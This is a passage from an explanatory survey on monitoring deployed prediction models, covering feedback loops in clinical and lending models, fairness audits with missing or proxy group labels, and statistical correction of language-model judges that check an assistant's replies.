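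The harm that occurs when a system is in use also depends on what staff do. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates the use of a model from the clinician's decision and from whether the treatment takes place. Suppose clinicians act on 80% of flags and 90% of the planned treatments happen. Then 72 of the 100 flagged patients get treatment, and with the same model about 26 deteriorate, compared with 20 if all 100 were treated.

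Measuring accuracy after deployment does not reliably answer either question. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that treats end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts reserving the therapy for patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

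As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 survive without it. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive either way. The new policy leads to 20 more deaths within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

Whether a rise in AUC is good news depends on who got treatment before and who gets it now:

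| Before the model | With the model, staff treat | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | Patients likely to do badly | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Everyone treated | Patients likely to do badly | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Nobody treated | Patients likely to do well | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone treated | Patients likely to do well | Harmful | Beneficial |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive these results for a simple setting with two kinds of patient. Most hospitals previously treated some patients and not others, so they can't look up the answer. In the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because deploying it has changed nobody's outcome.

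### Monitoring patients under standard care

A hospital that estimates the risk without intervention from the patients it didn't treat will usually get too low a figure, because those patients are usually healthier. Suppose 50 of the 100 flagged patients are severe cases, of whom 60% would deteriorate untreated, and 50 are moderate cases, of whom 20% would. Staff treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the moderate ones. That leaves 10 severe and 40 moderate cases untreated, of whom 6 and 8 deteriorate. The rate among untreated patients is therefore 14 in 50, or 28%, while 40% of all flagged patients would deteriorate if none were treated.

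Within each kind, however, untreated patients still deteriorate at the right rate, 60% or 20%. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) use this fact in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. Their monitor follows only patients under standard care and checks whether the outcome rate at each level of predicted risk has changed. It doesn't require each patient's probability of treatment, which is useful because that probability can shift as clinicians' trust in a model changes with experience.

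The method needs one of two assumptions. Under conditional exchangeability, patients with the same prediction and the same other recorded facts have the same untreated risk on average, whether or not they get treatment. This fails if a nurse notices that a patient looks ill but nobody records it. The alternative, time-constant selection bias, allows these unrecorded judgements as long as their effect stays the same. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, the deterioration rate might be 30% overall but 24% in those left untreated. If the untreated rate later rises to 34%, the monitor's estimate of the overall rate also rises by 10 points, to 40%.

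The monitor is a version of CUSUM that tests every possible time of change and uses an alarm limit set by simulation. In simulations with a target false alarm rate of 10%, it raised too many false alarms when it had few initial cases for estimating normal performance, but the rate approached 10% when it had more cases.

Feng and colleagues then varied how much clinicians trusted the model, from treating patients regardless of predicted risk to treating nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When risks changed by similar amounts among low-risk and high-risk patients, trust had little effect on how long the alarm took. When the change was largest among high-risk patients, greater trust delayed the alarm substantially, because few of those patients remained untreated.

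Retraining also delayed alarms. After a large change, the median alarm came 80 cases later for a continually retrained model than for a fixed one. After a smaller change, fewer than half of the runs with retraining raised an alarm, often because the model had already adapted, which is a good reason not to raise one. But in another simulation, clinicians began to rely more on unrecorded information just as risks changed. This violated the assumption of constant bias and cut the chance of detection by 30%.

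The researchers also applied the method to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using past records of 2,434 patients in San Francisco. When the model was left unchanged, the monitor raised an alarm in late 2020, after evidence had been building since May. Possible causes include new rules for giving anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients during the pandemic, and COVID-19 itself. A retrained model triggered no alarm, but its monitoring began only in October 2020, and the data that defined its normal performance included the months after May. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that retraining solved the problem.

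### Weighting by the chance of treatment

Inverse-probability weighting recovers the overall rate. It weights each untreated patient by one divided by the chance that a patient of that kind goes untreated. In the example, that chance is 20% for severe cases and 80% for moderate ones, so the 6 untreated severe patients who deteriorated count as 6/0.2 = 30, and the 8 moderate ones as 8/0.8 = 10. The total is 40 in 100, the true rate.

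The weights can be calculated only if every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated, a condition called positivity. If only 2% of severe cases went untreated, each untreated case would count as 50 patients, and a single outcome could greatly change the estimate. If staff treated every severe case, there would be no untreated ones to weight. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that hospitals often assign interventions by a fixed threshold, which makes weighting impossible. They recommend a randomised trial where feasible. Their method also uses the trial's treated patients, reweighting them to resemble the people who would or would not have had the outcome without treatment.

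*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares three requirements that a hospital might monitor for a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After the model makes a prediction, a clinician either books a follow-up appointment or doesn't. The requirements involve precision and negative predictive value (the share of patients predicted to avoid readmission who do avoid it). For each requirement, the data can come from ordinary care or from patients whose follow-up the hospital assigns at random.

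| Requirement | Assumptions with random follow-up | Assumptions with ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision and negative predictive value stay above set levels | Positivity | Positivity and conditional exchangeability |
| Both stay above set levels in each chosen subgroup | Positivity | Positivity and conditional exchangeability |
| Predicted risks are not too extreme for any subgroup | None | Conditional exchangeability |

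Randomisation guarantees positivity. Under ordinary care, checking the first two requirements also takes a preliminary study of how clinicians choose treatments, with no monitoring during that study. Checking the third needs no weights, because it compares each prediction directly with the outcome under the treatment the patient received.

The simulations followed 4,000 patients, with a sudden change after the first 500 and a false alarm rate of 10%. The twelve scenarios differed in the treatment affected, the subgroup affected, and whether risk rose by 10% or 20%. A naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to raise an alarm when the whole population changed, but partly because measured precision had already dropped when the model went into use. In other scenarios, it was among the slowest.

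Among the monitors that corrected for treatment, the one checking for extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the change, especially when the change was small or affected few patients. Random assignment sped up detection when outcomes changed for patients with follow-up appointments, because it gave more patients appointments than ordinary care did. It slowed detection when outcomes changed for patients without appointments. Whether the data came from random assignment or ordinary care made little difference to the monitor checking for extreme predictions.

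Feng and colleagues consider this monitor, used with data from ordinary care, a reasonable choice for the readmission model. But it is so sensitive that an alarm may mean that predictions are wrong for one tiny subgroup, or that they were never well calibrated. After an alarm, a hospital that promised a certain average precision would still have to check whether the model had fallen below it.

### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

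All these corrections assume that someone knows the system affects its outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test for this that an operator can run before deployment. A virtual coin toss gives each case a prediction of 0 or 1, people act on the prediction, and a statistical test compares the outcome rates of the two groups. Comparing cases a real model flagged with those it didn't wouldn't work, because a useful model flags people who already differ from the rest.

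If the outcome rates are a₀ and a₁, the estimated number of cases needed in each group is

N = χ² × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²],

where χ² is 3.84 for a 5% false alarm rate. For the hospital's rates of 40% and 20%, N is about 40. Lending can be performative too, since a high interest rate charged to a risky borrower may itself cause a default. If higher rates raised the lender's defaults from 8% to 10%, the test would need about 1,570 loans per group.

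These figures are too low for planning. At size N, the average result just reaches the threshold, so the test detects a real effect only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires about twice as many cases, or 82 patients and 3,200 loans per group.

In simulations, ten cases per group were enough to detect very large effects, while 10,000 were too few when the two rates were nearly equal. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the effects that a test can't detect with a given number of cases. They also tried the method on data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. The test detected an effect of placement on clicks for men's items (p = 0.014) but not for women's (p = 0.87). It detected the men's effect in only 9% of random samples of 10,000 recommendations and in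 52% of samples of 100,000.

This case study is more informative about sample sizes than about performativity. It uses placement on a page as a stand-in for a prediction, and the evidence that the effect for men is real comes from running the same test on the full data. The test also compares averages, so it would miss the effect of a prediction that helped half the people and harmed the other half equally. It doesn't account for late labels either.

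The researchers suggest repeating the test to monitor a changing system, but an operator would then have to allow for the added false alarms. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a different approach, which is to look for drift in a running system and try to determine whether the model or something outside it caused the drift.

### Random approvals and their ethics

The lender can get some of its missing labels by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject. Approving 5% of them would add 50 loans a month. If a quarter of these defaulted, the overall default rate would rise from 8% to about 8.8%, still within the limit. At that 25% default rate, the lender could approve at most 133 such applicants a month without breaking the constraint.

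After a year of these loans and another year of waiting, the lender would have outcomes for about 276 normally rejected applicants from A and 324 from B. If 75% in each group repaid, the equal opportunity gap would be about 8 points in favour of A, give or take 3. Without the random approvals, the possible range was more than 100 points wide.

*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) limits the cost of exploration by restricting how often a lender approves applicants below its cut-off and how far below the cut-off they can be. This protects the people least likely to repay, but their outcomes stay unknown. In a simulation of debt collection, *JUBILEE* (2026) found that choosing 8% of actions at random lowered the average score per decision by about 0.5%. The study did not measure the full effect on cash collected.

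*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with a Nigerian lender that automatically approved 4% of new applicants regardless of credit score, unless it suspected fraud. The first loans ranged from about $3 to $36. A survey of 1,618 people from the trial about three months later found that automatic approval had raised well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly by reducing depression. The study ruled out large effects on income and spending. Across the whole sample, 7% of loans ended in default, and 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once.

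These results weaken the objection that random approval harms people by giving them loans they can't repay. But the loans were tiny and usually due within 28 days, and the study covers only the first few months. The objection could still hold for a one-year loan large enough to ruin someone's finances.

In medicine, the equivalent is usually a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors don't see the model's score. The main objection is that doctors should use every helpful tool for each patient, while a hold-out sacrifices some patients' interests to benefit others. Real uncertainty about which treatment is better justifies randomised trials against a similar objection, but that justification no longer applies once a hospital has established that the score helps. Patients may also reasonably expect to be told about a score that could be calculated for them.

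Chislett and colleagues reply that scoring every patient also causes harm, because the scores alter outcomes and retraining on those outcomes makes the scores worse for all patients. Patients in the hold-out can still get the same treatments, and their doctors still use their own judgement. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices but produce an unrepresentative sample. Choosing whole hospitals or districts at random gives neighbours the same care but creates differences between places.

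The strength of this reply depends on what doctors would miss without the score. Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out could be defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish model that predicts emergency admissions over the next year, because the score is one factor among many and the harm from withholding it is probably small and not immediate. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its predictions every 15 minutes for hospital patients, for whom a missed warning could be fatal. But an inaccurate sepsis score is also especially dangerous, so it is often hardest to justify a hold-out for the models that most need clean data.

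*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) defends hold-outs mainly by arguing that there is often no viable alternative. This argument is less convincing for monitoring than for retraining, since a hospital can detect some changes from its untreated patients. It could also compare patients just above and just below a treatment threshold, who should be nearly alike. But *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) warns that model updates undermine this comparison, because one patient's data then affect another's treatment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) asks experts to judge what would have happened to patients whose outcomes were hidden by treatment decisions. Nobody can check these informed guesses against the missing outcomes.

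### People who learn the rule

Applicants can also change the data by adapting to the system. Some responses only change how risky an applicant looks, such as being added to a relative's old credit account to show a longer credit history. Others, such as paying off debts, can reduce the actual risk of default. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) notes that much of the theory treats every response as manipulation, although an action can improve both the application and the outcome.

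Suppose 150 applicants whom the lender would normally reject make their histories look long, and the lender approves them with a predicted default risk of 5%. If their true risk is still 25%, the default rate rises from 8% to 10.2%, which violates the limit. If they have become safer and default at 5%, the rate falls to 7.6%. The average predicted risk is 7.6% in both cases, so the lender can't tell which has happened until defaults arrive. It could find out sooner by checking the documents of a random sample.

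*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya that measured how people change their behaviour to influence a model's decisions. A smartphone app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them if a model classified them as, for example, high earners. When participants learned how the model worked, the performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. The drop was only about 8% for models that allowed for some behaviours being easier to change than others, such as sending more texts compared with receiving more calls.

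Keeping the rule secret gives some protection. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that participants who didn't know the details of the rule often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But applicants may learn the rule from each other, and the law may require a lender to explain its decisions. The experiment paid people to imitate a type, with no loan to repay, so the 23% measures lost classification accuracy, not extra defaults.

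## Uncertain group membership in fairness audits

Measuring the lender's approval gap requires no repayment data, but the lender must know each applicant's group, and many operators don't know this. US rules generally bar lenders from collecting applicants' race or ethnicity, except for mortgages, as Xin, Hooker and Huang explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026). Other companies may ask but get few answers. LinkedIn has this information for only about 6% of its US members, who volunteered it, as Osoba, He and colleagues report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026).

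### Random errors in group labels

Suppose the lender's true approval rates are now 60% for group A and 45% for group B, which violates its 10-point limit. The groups are equal in size, but 20% of the applicants recorded in each group really belong to the other. If these errors have nothing to do with who gets approved, the recorded approval rates are

A: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%

B: 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 48%.

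The 15-point gap appears as 9 points, and the lender seems to meet its limit. In general,

recorded gap = true gap × (1 − e_A − e_B),

where e_A is the share of recorded group A that belongs to B, and e_B is the reverse. *ℓBISG* (2026) derives a similar result for audits that assign each person a single race based on name and address. Within each area, the error is proportional to the total misclassification rate and always shrinks the gap, provided that people of the same race in the same place have the same outcomes whatever their names.

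Adding more applicants would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error in the estimated gap. With 100,000 people in each recorded group, the 95% interval for the gap is about 8.6 to 9.4 points. The sequential betting tests described earlier would have the same problem, because they would bet on the recorded gap.

If the lender knew the error rate, it could correct the recorded gap by dividing 9 by 0.6. But the result depends heavily on that rate. A recorded gap of 9 points means a true gap of 10 points if 5% of each recorded group is misplaced, and 11.25 points if 10% is. The lender therefore meets its limit only if the error rate is 5% or less.

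Group records with high overall accuracy can still distort a fairness audit when one group is small. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to group B, the rest belong to group A, and the records are right for 95% of each group. The records then place 140 people in B, but 45 of them, nearly a third, belong to A. A 15-point gap between the groups would be measured as about 10 points.

### Guessing race from names and addresses

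The best-known way to fill in missing race data in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines how common a surname is in each group with where the members of each group live:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group).

For example, 40% of people with an applicant's surname might belong to group B and the other 60% to group A. Her neighbourhood might contain 0.3% of all people in B but 0.1% of all people in A. Her probability of belonging to B is then 0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 67%. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank in 2013 over car loans to minority borrowers. Critics questioned whether such guesses could support penalties of that size.

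The method assumes that surname and place are independent within each group. Xin and colleagues note that this assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other. A more serious problem for an audit is that the method's errors may be related to the decisions the audit is checking.

Suppose the lender labels everyone in the North district as A and everyone in the South district as B, and is right 80% of the time. This time, approval depends only on the district, perhaps because incomes are higher in the North. The lender approves 60% of applicants in the North and 45% in the South, whatever their group. The true approval rates are then 57% for A and 48% for B. The measured gap is 15 points but the true gap is 9, so a lender that meets its limit can seem to violate it.

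*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) traces such errors to differences in outcomes both between places and between groups within the same place. Depending on how these differences combine, an audit can overstate or understate the gap between groups.

The lender could avoid assigning each applicant to one group. Someone with an 80% chance of belonging to A would count as 0.8 of an applicant in A and 0.2 of one in B. This works well for estimating the size of each group. When *ℓBISG* estimated the racial make-up of an electorate, using probabilities instead of single labels cut the average error from 2.3 to 1.0 percentage points. For gaps in approval rates, however, it can help or hurt:

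| What approval depends on | True gap | Gap using single labels | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | 15 points | 9 points | 5.4 points |
| District only | 9 points | 15 points | 9 points |

Counting by probability assumes that everyone in a district has the same chance of approval. This assumption holds in the second row but not in the first, where the method shrinks the gap a second time. The earlier correction, dividing by 0.6, is right for the first row but would wrongly raise the second row's 15 points to 25.

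Studies of real data have found errors in both directions. Xin and colleagues cite two analyses of mortgage data in which BISG overstated racial gaps, and one of small-business loan approvals, by Greenwald and others, in which proxies understated them. According to *STRATA* (2025), the error in the Greenwald study was as large as 43%. Xin and colleagues' own analysis linked the self-reported race of North Carolina voters to car insurance premiums in their postal areas. The errors in guessed race varied with an area's racial mix and economic conditions, and were still related to premiums after the researchers adjusted for other factors, so estimated gaps could be too small or too large.

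### The range of gaps that fit the data

If single labels give a gap of 9 points, the true gap could be 15 points if approval depends only on the group, or 5.4 if it depends only on the district. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows how to find every gap that fits the data. It assumes an auditor has two datasets. One contains each applicant's district and the lender's decision, and the other, such as a census, contains district and group. Neither contains both group and decision.

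Suppose each district has 1,000 applicants. The lender approves 570 in the North, where 800 applicants belong to A, and 480 in the South, where 800 belong to B. At one extreme, the lender approved all 200 applicants from B in the North and none of the 200 from A in the South, for a total of 370 of the 1,000 applicants in A and 680 of the 1,000 in B. At the other extreme, it approved none of the applicants from B in the North and all of those from A in the South, for a total of 770 from A and 280 from B. The true gap in approval rates could therefore be anywhere from 31 percentage points in favour of B to 49 percentage points in favour of A.

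The general rule is that if a share a of a district belongs to A and the lender approves a share p, the share who both belong to A and get approved is

at least max(0, a + p − 1) and at most min(a, p).

Adding up the extremes over all districts gives the limits for each group's approval rate. Kallus and colleagues prove that every approval-rate gap between groups in the resulting range is consistent with both datasets, so this is another case of identification uncertainty.

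Better proxies narrow the range. In the table below, the true approval rates are 60% and 45%, and approval depends only on the group.

| Share of each district in its main group | Gap using single labels | Range of possible true gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 points | −31 to 49 points |
| 95% | 13.5 points | 3.5 to 23.5 points |
| 98% | 14.4 points | 10.4 to 18.4 points |

At 95%, the auditor can tell that the lender favours A but not whether it violates the limit. The auditor needs a proxy at about 98% to establish the violation without further assumptions. Proxies that predict the decision also help. For instance, if the lender approved everyone in a district, both groups there would have an approval rate of 100%.

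Assumptions can narrow the range too. If group and decision are unrelated within each district, the only possible value is the one that comes from counting people by probability. Kallus and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic, since a surname and an address rarely capture everything that links race to a decision. A milder assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar people have similar patterns. For example, the share of approved applicants who belong to A might change only gradually with income. Neither dataset can confirm this, but an auditor who knows the market may be able to justify it.

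The researchers tried the method on 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They hid the applicants' self-reported race and used county, income or both as proxies. Each range for the gap between one group and the rest contained the true gap, but was wide and included zero. County was more informative than income, and adding income to county barely helped. With income alone, a smoothness assumption was enough to show that White applicants' approval rate was at least about as high as Black applicants', but not how large any difference was. Surnames, which the data lacked, would probably have narrowed the ranges.

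A second test concerned warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between patients. It used data on 4,891 patients to check how often an algorithm recommended a high dose to those who needed one. The researchers could establish, using genetic variants as the proxy for race, that it did so less often for Asian patients than for others. These variants are unusually informative because they are related to both race and the correct dose, and a lender is unlikely to have a comparable proxy.

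An auditor can publish the whole range instead of a single figure, and Tomar's *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes what else to disclose.

### Group labels that arrive late

Records of a patient's race can change from month to month, even though race itself normally doesn't. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,310,700 adult patients from more than 1,000 primary care practices across all 50 US states. It excludes about 900,000 people whose race never appeared in the records.

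They measured delay from the first date on which a patient's race could have been available. This was either when the patient's date of birth first appeared or when the practice first recorded any patient's race, whichever was later. The delay ended when the patient's race reached the organisation that compiled the data. It therefore includes the time practices took to pass on information they already had, and an outside auditor would also have to wait for them to do so.

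More than 73% of patients had some delay, and over half waited at least 60 days. Records arrived faster for American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients than for White, Black and Asian patients. White patients made up 81% of those with a delay and 77% of those without one. Hispanic patients made up 10% of those with a delay and 14% of those without one. Patients with delays also had more visits and were less healthy. For example, 27% had a diagnosis of high blood pressure, compared with 20% of the others.

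To measure the effect on audits, the researchers studied 1,776,729 patients from the first quarter of 2018. Just after the quarter ended, the records contained race for only 59% of them. The researchers calculated how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each racial group at that point, and again once everyone's race was known. They kept the health data fixed, so any difference between the two results came from the late race records.

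Across all groups and measures, the early national rates were off by an average of 2.15 percentage points. Most were too low because they left out patients who tended to be sicker. The table shows the errors in each group's rate and in the gaps between pairs of groups.

| Measure | Average error in rates | Average error in gaps | Gaps in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.8 points | 0.6 points | 7% |
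| High blood pressure | 1.5 points | 1.1 points | 6% |
| Depression | 0.9 points | 0.6 points | 5% |
| Depression screening | 1.0 points | 0.9 points | 11% |
| Electrocardiogram | 3.9 points | 2.1 points | 14% |
| Blood sugar (HbA1c) test | 4.8 points | 1.3 points | 14% |

Errors in the gaps between groups are smaller than errors in the groups' rates because errors in the same direction partly cancel. Early rates for the blood sugar test were 4 to 6 points too low in every group, so the gaps changed much less.

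Some state and practice estimates had larger errors than the national figures. In 37 states, the average error in rates was at least as large as the national one, although in California it was only 1.2 points. In Arkansas, early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but data available three years later showed a gap of more than 5 points for the same quarter. At individual practices, most errors were close to zero, but 13% of the estimates were off by more than 10 points. Some of those large errors probably occurred because a few missing patients can change a small practice's rate considerably.

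The team then tried to fill in the missing records using a version of BISG that adds first names. This reduced the average error in rates for all six measures, but significantly reduced the error in gaps between groups for only three: diabetes, electrocardiograms and blood sugar tests. The method often overestimated rates for minority groups but never for White patients, so the errors didn't cancel out. It also identified some groups much better than others, with an AUC of 0.94 for Hispanic patients and 0.68 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

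The size of these errors depends on how quickly the records arrive. Delays affected gaps more in early 2017 than in early 2019, when the effect was minor. Gosciak and colleagues couldn't establish what caused the delays, although rates of delay differed between record-keeping systems. Operators that report every quarter benefit from recalculating earlier quarters as records come in. If the gaps for those quarters keep changing, the latest one probably will too.

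### Computing group statistics without seeing individual data

Asking people which group they belong to avoids the errors of guessing, but companies may not be allowed to hold the answers, and applicants may not trust companies with them. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a hiring platform to calculate fairness statistics without learning any candidate's group. It uses secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data.

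After candidates learn whether they were successful, the platform sends them to a page run by an independent third party, such as a research centre. There they can choose to state their ethnicity or other sensitive characteristics. The third party converts each answer G into a number, draws a random number R, and splits the answer into two shares:

company's share = G + R, third party's share = −R.

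If a candidate's group has the code 2 and the random number is 57, the shares are 59 and −57. They add up to 2, but neither reveals the group on its own. In practice, such systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so each share looks random. The third party then deletes the original answer. For candidates who decline to answer, it creates shares of a dummy value, so the company can't tell who answered.

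The two parties find the approval rate in group 2 by jointly checking whether each candidate's hidden sum equals 2 and counting how many of the matching candidates succeeded. The calculation reveals only the totals. On artificial data, the results matched an ordinary calculation to about eight decimal places. The privacy guarantee holds only if both parties follow the procedure and don't pool their shares. Totals for very small groups could still reveal individual results, since the success rate of a one-person group is that person's result.

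The legal reason for using a third party is that consent must be freely given. He and colleagues, writing before the 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act took effect, note that the Act's exception for using sensitive data to detect bias covers only training, validation and testing datasets. After release, a company would in practice need explicit and freely given consent under the EU's data protection law, and job candidates may feel unable to refuse an employer. Asking through an independent body after the hiring decision reduces that pressure.

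The team tested the system on data from InfoJobs, a Spanish employment platform, covering 1,778,532 applications from the first half of 2024. The calculations took about 46 minutes. But the company acted as the third party, and the test used only age and gender, which candidates had already provided. The test therefore shows that the computation is practical at this scale, but it did not measure how many candidates would reveal their ethnicity to a real third party.

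The measured gap in approval rates can depend heavily on who answers. In the earlier example, the true approval rates are 60% in A and 45% in B, with 1,000 applicants in each group. If half of both approved and rejected applicants in A answer, but in B half of the approved and only 30% of the rejected do, the respondents from B are 225 approved and 165 rejected applicants. Their approval rate is 58%, so the 15-point gap appears as about 2 points. Asking after the decision lets applicants consent more freely, but it also gives rejected applicants a reason not to answer. He and colleagues leave open how hiring outcomes affect willingness to answer.

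They suggest giving more weight to the kinds of people who answered less often, which works if willingness to answer depends only on facts the company knows, such as education. Weighting fails when willingness also depends on the group itself. In the example, weighting respondents to restore the correct numbers of approved and rejected applicants still leaves a gap of about 2 points, because rejected applicants in B answer less often than those in A. The remaining option is to calculate the range of gaps that different assumptions about the non-respondents would allow, which may be too wide to be useful.

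LinkedIn had this difficulty when it tried to correct its 6% sample. Osoba and colleagues report that the corrected estimates showed the right direction of bias, but that its size was hard to estimate accurately. The company instead combines the sample with BISG probabilities in a private calculation between two of its own teams. Before using the survey answers, it changes some of them at random so that nobody can be sure what a particular member said. With six categories, the chance of keeping the true answer is e^ε/(e^ε + 5), where a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 2, about 60% of answers stay the same. This again introduces random errors into the group labels, but the company knows the exact error rate, so it can correct for them on average.

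### When the recorded outcome is biased

Even perfect group labels are not enough to calculate outcome-based measures, such as equal opportunity, accurately if the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters. A common example is a model that is meant to predict who will commit another crime but is judged against arrests, even though many crimes never lead to an arrest.

As an invented case, take two groups of 1,000 people, with 300 in each who reoffend. The model flags 200 of those 300 and 70 of the other 700, so it wrongly flags 10% of non-offenders in both groups. But the police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A and 80% of those in the more heavily policed group B, whether or not the model flagged them. An auditor who treats everyone without an arrest as innocent gets these results:

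| Group | People not arrested | Flagged among them | Apparent false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 850 | 170 | 20% |
| B | 760 | 110 | 14% |

The model seems to treat A worse, although it treats both groups alike. An operator could close the apparent gap by flagging more people in B, which would also flag more innocent people. Waiting longer wouldn't correct the error, because the missing arrests will never happen.

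Hiring has a similar problem, because equal opportunity compares qualified candidates, and somebody has to decide who is qualified. He and colleagues point out that platforms can't check every candidate by hand and may have to rely on algorithmic matching scores, which can be biased. Suppose 100 candidates in each group are qualified, but the score correctly identifies 90 in group A and only 60 in group B. If recruiters interview 80% of the identified candidates and none of the others, an audit based on the score finds an interview rate of 80% in both groups, although the true rates among qualified candidates are 72% in A and 48% in B.

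The lender's records can go wrong in the same way. If 12% of borrowers in each group fall behind on their payments, but loan officers offer a new payment plan to half of the late borrowers in A and only a quarter of those in B, the recorded default rates are 6% for A and 9% for B. A model retrained on these records could give applicants from B higher predicted risks, even though both groups fell behind at the same rate.

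## Safety constraints on language models and agents

Suppose the lender adds a chat assistant, built on a language model, to answer customers' questions. It also sets a new limit of 0.15% on the share of the assistant's replies that promise a loan the lender hasn't approved. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, but no later event shows whether a reply made such a promise, so somebody has to read the reply and decide. AI agents, which take actions such as running code or sending emails, often need the same kind of review, because a log records what an agent did but not whether the rules allowed it.

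People can't read every reply, so operators often use another language model as a judge. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring among the field's open questions. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) notes that language model safety has no agreed formal definition, so in practice the deployed classifier's flags define it. Human judges aren't a perfect standard either. Psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

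### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The judge's sensitivity is its recall, the share of violations it flags. Suppose its sensitivity is 95%, its specificity is 99%, and 0.1% of replies truly break the rule. Of 100,000 replies, 100 are violations. The judge flags 95 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 acceptable replies. The flagged rate is therefore 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. If the lender knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards:

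true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for chance variation in both the judged cases and the human-labelled cases used to estimate the judge's error rates. In simulations with 200 human labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

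When violations are rare, the correction is sensitive to small changes in the judge's specificity. If specificity falls unnoticed to 98.9%, the judge flags 1.19% of replies, and the formula, still using 99%, gives a true rate of about 0.2%. The lender would conclude that its assistant had broken the 0.15% limit, although the assistant hadn't changed. If specificity rose to 99.1% instead, the estimate would fall just below zero.

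Measuring specificity precisely enough also takes a lot of labeling. People would have to label about 38,000 acceptable replies to know it to within 0.1 percentage points, but they could estimate the violation rate itself about as precisely by reading 3,800 random replies. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected model judge gives more precise estimates than human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough and the true rate isn't too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, though one did on another benchmark.

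The lender would do better to use the judge to choose what people read. If people check all 1,094 flagged replies, they find the 95 violations, and the false flags no longer distort the estimate. The five missed violations are among the other 98,906 replies. If people also read a random 6,000 of those and find no violation, at most about 0.05% of the unflagged replies, or 49, are violations. The total is then at most 144 in 100,000, which is within the limit.

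### When the judge's accuracy changes

The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on today's replies as on the replies that people labelled. If so, the formula still works when the true rate changes, whereas prediction-powered estimates can be wrong if the human labels are old. For example, suppose a judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and people labelled its test cases when 25% of answers were correct. If 50% are now correct, a basic prediction-powered estimate gives 40%, while the formula gives 50%.

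The comparison reverses when the labels come from the current data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the prediction-powered estimate is then the more precise of the two in large samples, so a lender that can afford fresh labels should prefer it.

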